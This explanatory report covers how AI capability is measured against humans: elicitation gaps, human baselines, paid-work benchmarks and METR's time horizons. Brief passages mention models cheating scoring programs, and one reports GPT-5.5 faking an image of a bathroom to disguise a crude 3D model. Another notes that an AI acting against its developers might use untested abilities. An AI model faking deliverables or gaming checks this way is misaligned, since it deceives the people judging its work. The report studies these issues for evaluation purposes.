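# Measuring general AI capability against humans, and why evaluations can underestimate it

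## What does it mean to measure what an AI system can do?

Capability evaluation is the practice of testing AI systems to find out what they can do. Developers test a model before they release it, government institutes look for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and academic researchers compare models with each other and with people. Most of this work uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred biology questions or a collection of real software faults to repair. The result is usually a percentage. It depends on both the model and how the testers set it up, and a different setup can change the score enough to turn a reassuring result into an alarming one.

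### How a model becomes a working system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into stages. The first large stage is pretraining, in which developers feed a neural network an immense quantity of text and other data. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever it makes a mistake. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A base model has absorbed a great deal of information but mostly just continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow an exam question with an answer or with another exam question.

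Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, using human preferences or automatic checks, such as testing whether a program runs.

Developers then surround the model with other software, including a scaffold, which gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can search the web, run code, look at the result and try again. They can also let the model use more computation on each task (inference compute), for example by having it write long chains of reasoning before it answers. According to the same survey, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, and less from making models larger. More of what a system can do therefore depends on choices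 that a tester may not reproduce.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much one of those choices, the scaffold, matters. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models on 139 of its questions, with three attempts at each, in three scaffolds. One was a simple loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. Another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, accuracy differed between the best and worst scaffold by 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault; if those runs are counted as failures, the difference is 14 points.

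At the harder level, Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. This contradicted Starace's prediction, made before collecting any data, that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The simple loop had a different web-browsing tool from the other two scaffolds, so some of the difference may come from the tool rather than from how the work was organised. Which of the two caused it hardly matters to someone reading a published score, because the model's weights were the same throughout.

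Rankings seem to be more stable than scores. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a method for testing base models as agents, on tasks where they must act over many steps. When the researchers gave the models the same light fine-tuning, their ranking on the test did not change. A stable ranking helps a developer choose between two models, but it is less useful for deciding whether a model has passed a fixed level, because every score can rise without changing the order. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a test configuration if it leaves out how the testers drew those capabilities out.

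### Capability, performance and propensity

Suppose Anna ran ten kilometres last Sunday in 52 minutes, on a hot day and after a bad night's sleep. That is her performance. On a cool morning, rested and with someone to set the pace, she could run it in 46 minutes, which is her capability. With a season of coaching it might be 42, so her capability depends on how much preparation we allow. Left to herself, Anna runs about twice a month, which is her propensity. Someone judging by Sunday's time would wrongly conclude that she can't run ten kilometres in under 50 minutes, and knowing how often she runs wouldn't help them find out.

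The same distinctions apply to AI systems. Performance is what a system did in one test, while capability is what it can do under the best conditions achievable with a stated amount of effort. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the older psychological term "competence" for much the same idea, and notes that a system that fails a test may still have the competence to pass it.

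Propensity, what a system tends to do, has to be measured differently from capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as a hidden property of which more is always better, with higher levels allowing a system to succeed on harder tasks. A propensity can instead have an ideal range. An assistant with too little caution deletes the wrong files, while one with too much asks for permission at every step and never finishes. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) accounts for this by giving each test item a lower and an upper limit, then estimates a model's position on a scale from −3 to +3.

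Testers can easily confuse what a model can do with what it will do. A model trained to refuse every question about pathogens will score close to zero on a test of dangerous biology, however much it knows. For this reason, some developers keep low-refusal versions of their models for testing, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on the practices of the large AI companies. The opposite mistake is to treat an ability as an intention. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, showing that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

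### A formal definition

Evaluators have not settled on one meaning of "capability". *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) compares several. Classical test theory reports average performance, while other theories estimate a hidden ability or the mastery of listed skills, and results under different theories are not directly comparable. For safety decisions, maximum performance is the natural choice, because people trying to misuse a system will look for prompts that work better than average. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this approach, using the score likely to be accessible with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would spend.

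Elicitation is the work of getting a system to show its capability, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. Write S(M, T, e) for the score that model M would get on average on tasks T with elicitation method e, and let B stand for all the methods that fit within a stated budget of money, time, skill and access. Then:

**Capability:** C(M, T, B) = the maximum of S(M, T, e) over all methods e in B

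**Elicitation gap of a test that used method e₀:** G = C(M, T, B) − S(M, T, e₀)

If e₀ is within the budget, the gap cannot be negative, because a maximum is at least as large as each of the values it is taken over. Every valid test result is therefore a lower bound on capability, meaning that the true value may be higher but not lower. To get an upper bound, which capability cannot exceed, directly from test results, a tester would have to try every method in B, including those nobody has invented yet. Testing with too little elicitation, or the wrong kind, is called under-elicitation, and it makes the gap large.

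The word "valid" matters because a model can score above its capability if it saw the answers during training or found a way to cheat the scoring program. Luck can also inflate a score. A tester who tries fifty prompts on the same hundred questions and reports the best result has partly selected for luck, and should confirm that prompt's score on new questions.

The definition has to include a budget, because without one the maximum means very little. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to a vast range of outputs, so with unlimited attempts almost any answer turns up eventually. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, ask which behaviours a model can practically produce under finite budgets, and call this set its accessible support. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, while others are rare on a single attempt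 but appear when the model is sampled many times. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, which makes it a fairly capable tool for a user who can recognise a correct solution. Other behaviours require a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling does not reliably produce them.

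Li and Liu also show why a little training can change a score so much. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. At its optimum, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. A good answer that starts out a thousand times less likely than a bad one becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is higher by more than β × ln 1000, or about 6.9β. Li and Liu call this elicitation, because the training only shifts probability towards answers already within the model's reach. They call it creation when training adds behaviour that was out of reach before, for example through demonstrations by a stronger system.

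The line between the two is blurry in practice. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea, but there is no single agreed way to estimate it. For questions of misuse, the line may not matter much. If an attacker could afford the training, its effects belong in the budget, whatever they are called. It is harder to settle how large the budget should be. Google DeepMind's researchers concede that there will always be another way to improve a score, and they leave open how much effort is enough.

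### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, three teams test the same model on the same set of hacking tasks, and a company policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can score 60% or more.

| Set-up | Score | Reported verdict | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 30% | Safely below 60% | At least 40 points |
| With tools | 55% | Safely below 60% | At least 15 points |
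| After fine-tuning | 70% | Above 60% | Unknown, possibly zero |

Two of the three teams would report the model as safely below the threshold, even though both ran their tests and counted their results correctly. Their mistake is treating a lower bound as the capability itself. A safety margin would help only partly. If each team had added ten points to allow for under-elicitation, the team with tools would no longer have reported the model as safely below the threshold, but the team with the plain prompt still would have. Choosing a large enough margin requires knowing the gap between the measured score and the model's actual capability, which a single test does not show.

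The verdict in the example also depends on the budget. Suppose outsiders can reach the model only through the company's own website, where they can attach tools but cannot fine-tune. If 55% is the best that anyone could get under those conditions, the verdict "below" is correct for that budget. It stops being correct once someone publishes or steals the weights, because outsiders can then fine-tune the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, similarly calls for testers to match their methods to the access that outsiders will have, and to include fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights.

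### Success and failure are unequal evidence

A success in a valid test shows that an ability exists, but a failure does not show that it is absent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a cybersecurity example in which a test score was a valid lower bound on a model's ability but a very poor estimate of it. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of memory faults called buffer overflows. After another team built a better scaffold around it, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

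*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats absence as a statistical hypothesis. It tests whether the number of successes in a set of independent trials is low enough to conclude that the true success rate is below some safety limit. A model that fails 100 times out of 100 could still have a success rate of nearly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence, and getting that figure below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings rested on too few trials for the policy claims attached to them. More trials would fix that problem only for the set-up tested, so 3,000 failures with a plain prompt would not show whether the model would also fail with tools.

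Evaluations can miss abilities, but a model may also fail a test simply because it cannot do the task. Gaps in testing "create uncertainty", according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, but that uncertainty is not evidence that a model has a hidden ability or is dangerous.

Decisions about AI development depend on ruling abilities out. A company that wants to release a model without special safeguards needs grounds to believe that the model cannot, for example, help a novice make a known biological weapon. A government that lets training continue relies on a similar belief that the model is below its capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model's scores stay below levels fixed in advance, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. The same framework describes any one-time elicitation of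 a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed that tests give lower bounds but objected that the whole point of testing is to establish an upper bound.

Evaluators can argue for an upper bound on what a model can do, even if they can't measure one. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the reasoning. If a team of testers is at least as good as the people of concern at getting dangerous work out of the model, and the team fails, those people would probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for human misuse, particularly where testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without refusals, but they doubt that current evaluations meet the standard. The testers' advantage disappears if the weights leak. It also shrinks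 over time as outsiders find better prompts and tools, which is why the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may treat a result as valid only for a limited period. The argument is weakest for an AI system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because such a system might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out.

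## Which people is an AI compared with, and on what work?

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same test. Completing 55% of a set of hacking tasks is alarming for a model if professional security testers manage 40%, but unremarkable if first-year students manage 90%. Researchers therefore often give the same tasks to a group of people and publish the result as a human baseline. Claims that an AI system has reached "human level" are based on these baselines, so a claim can be true for one group of people, or one way of counting, and false for another.

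### Choosing the people and the conditions

A human baseline might consist of average adults, trained professionals, the best specialists in a field or a whole team. The right choice depends on the question. To learn whether a model would let a novice do something dangerous, testers need to know what novices can do without it. If the question is whether a model could take over a research laboratory's work, testers would have to compare it with a team of specialists, because a team does that work now.

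The comparison also depends on the test conditions. People do worse when they are short of time, badly paid or new to a type of question, and better when they have a calculator or a web browser. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out that people also get tired, whereas an algorithm can repeat the same task many times without tiring. Researchers must also decide how many attempts each side gets, and whether one success is enough.

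Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, provide figures that show how far the verdict can move. Their benchmark consists of questions that should be easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people, working without calculators or web search, each answered 136 questions once. The models answered those questions and three close variants of each, 544 prompts in all, six times apiece. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 compare with those for people as follows:

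| What counts as success | Claude Opus 5.5 | People | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 91.2% | 90.8% | About level |
| At least one of four answers is right | 94.2% | 100% | People ahead |
| All four answers are right | 87.8% | 63.2% | Model ahead |

The four human answers to each question come from four different people, since nobody answered the same question twice. People reach 100% in the second row because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four had answered correctly. A majority vote of the four would have scored 100% for the same reason. Comparing the model's best of four answers with one person's single answer would put the model ahead, by 94.2% to 90.8%. The human figures cover only the original questions, but the variants were about equally hard for the leading models, so this probably explains little of the difference.

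Published human baselines often omit the details readers need to choose between such verdicts. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist they drew from measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although developers often use them to claim "superhuman" results.

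*HumanVQA* (2026) reports a narrower audit, of 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those 49, one stated a time limit for participants and one stated their screen resolution. These omissions are serious because someone who glances at a detailed chart for five seconds will make mistakes they would avoid with a minute and a larger screen.

Better reporting would take fairly little effort. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, developers should state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

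### Separating performance from competence

Even a well-documented comparison can be unfair. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that people and machines with similar underlying abilities may behave differently on a test because of superficial obstacles. Firestone borrows this distinction between performance and competence, or capability, from psychologists who study infants and animals.

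Babies seem to know that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists show them puppet shows in which an object floats in mid-air, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. They still drop their toys, apparently because they lack the motor control to act on what they know. Removing a physical obstacle can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

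Firestone recommends treating machines in the same way, and describes three methods, each with an example from image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a recognition system mistake a cat for a dog. One team passed the pictures through a model of the human retina before the system received them. The changes that still fooled the system now gave the cat doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.
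- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some systems label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They have to choose from a fixed list and can't answer "none of these". When people had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each side a suitable version of the task.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks past a certain point. Machines seemed to decline gradually, until a team selected the patches by testing machines instead of people. The machines then showed the same sudden drop.

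Firestone found one difference between people and machines that he could not attribute to an unfair test. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Other researchers had attributed such failures to the networks' one-way design, in which information never flows back to earlier layers. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that this feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks, which casts doubt on that explanation. A failure in one set of networks, even on a fair test, is therefore weak evidence about what machines in general can learn.

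A comparison can also be unfair because it expects too much of people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, critics often complain that language models invent facts, which people can also do. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people a question about an event that had never happened, three answered with the name of a real treaty.

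Firestone wanted to know whether machines process information as people do. Employers and governments usually want to know how much a system could accomplish in practice. For that purpose, a fair comparison gives each side the time and tools it would really have, and reports both. It would be a mistake to slow the model down to human speed or take away a professional's usual software.

### Paid professional work

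The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to this. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed it with the data company Scale AI (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The researchers bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers and added some projects from other sources, for a total of 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. The projects took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, and the average price was about $630.

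An AI system receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three evaluators compare its result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, reached 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic, with 36% of the AI deliverables incomplete and 18% including corrupted files.

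The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which came out in mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the increase probably comes from better elicitation. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By the time of the Fable 5 test, each system had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also acted as a demanding client, sending work back for revision until it accepted the work or the money ran out.

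However, the models themselves must account for much of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the evaluators extended the time limit and installed more software. Fable 5 later scored almost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in the same general set-up, though its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it cost more to run.

The automation rate compares an AI's work on each project with that of one specialist, and the freelancers who supplied most of the projects had on average worked more than 2,300 hours on the platform. The specialist's own work meets this standard by definition, but a second freelancer with the same brief might well fall short of it on some projects. A score of 100% would therefore be better than many competent professionals could manage, and a score of 41.3% does not mean that the AI has 41% of human ability.

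The comparison also depends on the judges. When the Center tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and malformed. To detect this, an evaluator had to open the 3D file in the right software, which AI judges still do unreliably.

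OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with professionals in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built 1,320 tasks from their own work, which take people about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment firm has to prepare a quote for a customer. Experts compare the AI's result with a professional's and can declare a tie.

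In February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of GDPval's comparisons with professionals and tied 14%. On the Remote Labor Index, the best AI system at the time matched professionals on about 4% of tasks. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit language models, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards design, video and audio.

Current performance on GDPval is harder to describe, because some recent results come from a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1,861 on it, more than 100 points above Fable 5. These scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, which show how often one model beats another. When Brand and Burnham examined this version, an AI model judged the work and the comparison included no human work, so the ratings could not show how often a model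 matched a professional. The 74% figure for wins and ties does show this, but it is ten months old, and newer models have overtaken the one it describes.

### Questions that people find easy

A system can do well at professional work, which is difficult for most people, and still make mistakes that a child would notice. Humanity's First Exam, the source of the mug-counting question, tests for such mistakes. To be included, a question had to be easy to explain, need no special expertise and have defeated at least one model in a trial. Variants of these questions change the names, order or layout but keep the same logic.

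The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. A stricter test required a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that test, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Requiring a model to be right every time also widens small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on the stricter test.

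Astra's single-try accuracy was 97.8%. If its errors were independent, it would get 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did much better because it fails a few prompts nearly every time and answers the rest reliably. Users can work around a predictable weakness more easily than an occasional random error. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

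The results do not show that people are more consistent than models. A person who is right 90.8% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's errors may cluster too, but no people took the stricter test, so their score could be well above or well below the models' 85.8%. The choice of questions also favours people, because a question was included only if a model failed it and at least three of four people could solve it. On the full set of 315 candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time.

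### People working with AI

At work, most people use AI as a tool, so testing people and AI separately misses what they can do in combination. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They expect these to steer developers towards helping workers instead of replacing them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, similarly criticise the field's focus on what AI can do alone. Joint performance is often the relevant measure for risk too, since a malicious user would work with the model and correct its mistakes.

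Here the human baseline is the same kind of person without AI, and the difference AI makes is called uplift. The obvious way to measure it is to randomly allow AI on some tasks and not others, then compare the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has run such trials with software developers and found that the method becomes less reliable as AI improves. METR (2026) reports that the trial was probably missing the most active users of AI, mainly because developers now expect so much from it. Someone who relies on AI all day has little reason to join a study that forbids it on some tasks. The lower pay, $50 an hour compared with $150 in an earlier trial, probably discouraged others. If the missing developers are the ones who benefit most from AI, the trial will understate uplift.

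Some developers also said that they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suit AI. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work. Suppose that Maria, an analyst, starts adding an interactive chart to each of her reports because AI lets her build one in ten minutes instead of ten hours. She is now 60 times faster at making charts, but she never used to make them, and her reports may be only slightly more useful. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop people from choosing work that suits AI, but it would also leave out any benefit of choosing different work.

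Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, but they depend on people's guesses. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is that large.

### Uneven ability

AI systems and people have different strengths and weaknesses. On the candidate questions for Humanity's First Exam, people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Models had some of their lowest scores on counting objects and reading text in images, two of the easiest categories for people. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better.

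More thinking time does not remove the difference. On the strict test, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation when it reasoned for longer, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images.

AI performance is similarly uneven in paid work. The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less successful on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer, which makes it harder to measure AI ability in human working time. Models could do some digital art and coding tasks in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

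With a profile like this, "as able as a human" can mean at least two things: as good on average, or as good at everything. The average depends on how much weight each skill gets. In an invented example, a model scores 95% on mathematics and 60% on images, while people score 75% and 85%. If mathematics makes up a share *w* of the test, the overall scores are:

**Model:** 95*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 35*w*

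**People:** 75*w* + 85(1 − *w*) = 85 − 10*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 5/9, or about 56%. The model would rank above people on a test with more mathematics than that and below them on a test with less, even though neither side's abilities had changed. If the model had to match people at everything, it would fail whatever the weights until its weakest skill caught up, and by then it might be far beyond any person at mathematics. A definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to specify which standard it uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which seems a reasonable description of a system that matches people on a weighted average but not at every skill.

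### Comparing whole jobs

Comparing AI with people on whole jobs would avoid much of the arbitrariness in choosing test questions. The job determines how much each skill counts, because an accountant has to do as much arithmetic, writing and talking to clients as the work requires. Whole jobs also expose weaknesses that an average score would hide, since even an excellent analysis is of little use if the file won't open.

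Existing benchmarks cover only part of what employees do. The Remote Labor Index tests complete projects, but it leaves out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team, such as tutoring and project management. Brand and Burnham point out that both this benchmark and GDPval supply the necessary information at the start and require a single finished product. Employees usually have to find out what their manager wants, search through disorganised files and revise their work after feedback. Brand and Burnham think high scores would mean that people hand over more individual tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, while the jobs themselves would remain.

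In a small test closer to real employment, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. This is one employer's judgement about one kind of office, but it also suggests that success on self-contained tasks overstates how well a model would do in a job.

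Choosing which jobs to include also raises the problem of weights again. GDPval selects occupations from the sectors that contribute most to GDP. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call that a mistake because the effects of AI are spread unevenly across the economy. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate in favour of fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers only investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its best score was 30% in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a revised version. That is far above the best result on the Remote Labor Index, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because APEX-Agents checks answers against a list of requirements, not against a professional's work.

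Testing an AI on whole jobs is a good standard for an employer deciding whether to replace a worker, or for a government forecasting unemployment. It is less suitable for judging how dangerous the AI is. A model that can't count mugs or sit through a client meeting would fail at most office jobs, but it could still find flaws in the software that runs a power grid.

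## Can the length of a task in human working time serve as a scale?

Testers can also measure an AI system's ability in minutes or hours of human working time. They record how long each task takes a skilled person, then look for the length at which the system begins to fail. METR proposed this method in March 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how METR's graph of the results spread widely among researchers, engineers and businesspeople, often with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

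Hours of work are easier to grasp than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, and the scale has no upper limit. But hours measure difficulty only if longer tasks are harder for AI. In its summary of the 2025 research, METR suggests that they are harder because AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can never recover from a mistake, would complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks.

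Human working time strongly predicted which of METR's tasks the models could complete. It did not strongly predict success on the Remote Labor Index, probably because the Index mixes animation, architecture and music, while METR's tasks are mostly software work. Working time seems to be a usable measure of difficulty mainly among similar tasks.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out how the organisation estimates it:

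1. Collect tasks. METR combines two existing sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, with some short software tasks of its own. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result.
2. Time people on them. METR pays skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, to finish the tasks as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.
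3. Run the AI agents. METR chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small development set, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Reviewers check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough computation.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of human time.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in the fourth step has this form:

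**P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))**

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the time horizon. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope β describes how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of *t* lowers the expression in brackets by β. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the probability of success is 50%.

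If a model has a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6, an 8-hour task is two doublings longer than its horizon, so its chance of success is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. At the model's 80% horizon, σ(x) equals 0.8, which means x is ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings below 2 hours, which is about 24 minutes. The same model could therefore be described as having a horizon of 2 hours or 24 minutes, depending on how much reliability the user needs.

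For 99% reliability, the horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR does not report horizons at that level because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also change the result.

A 2-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's reliability can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks fall into which group can rely on the model far more than "50%" suggests.

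Long tasks also have to be single pieces of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems takes a person a thousand hours, but METR would count it as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide up the problems. Repairing a complicated program might count as a long task if each repair exposes another fault.

### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because METR replaced the underlying tasks and scores in January 2026 with *Time Horizon 1.1*. The update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31.

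The new tasks changed the estimates for old models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but this had a relatively small effect. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the trend became steeper:

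| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (with original scores for the oldest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

METR changed the collection again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research and includes a combined index of capability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection, as well as more open-ended work.

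*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That rate is about tenfold growth a year, much faster than the original trend of doubling every seven months. It isn't evidence that growth sped up further in 2026, because the January tasks had already given a doubling time of about three months for models from 2024 onwards.

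### Are all doublings the same size?

To say that progress is speeding up, researchers need a scale with equal steps, like Celsius, where one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so any graph of AI capability can distort the growth it is meant to show. A test can show which of two models is more capable by ranking them correctly, but claims about exponential growth depend on how far apart the models are.

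METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Elsewhere it was close to METR's straight line. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

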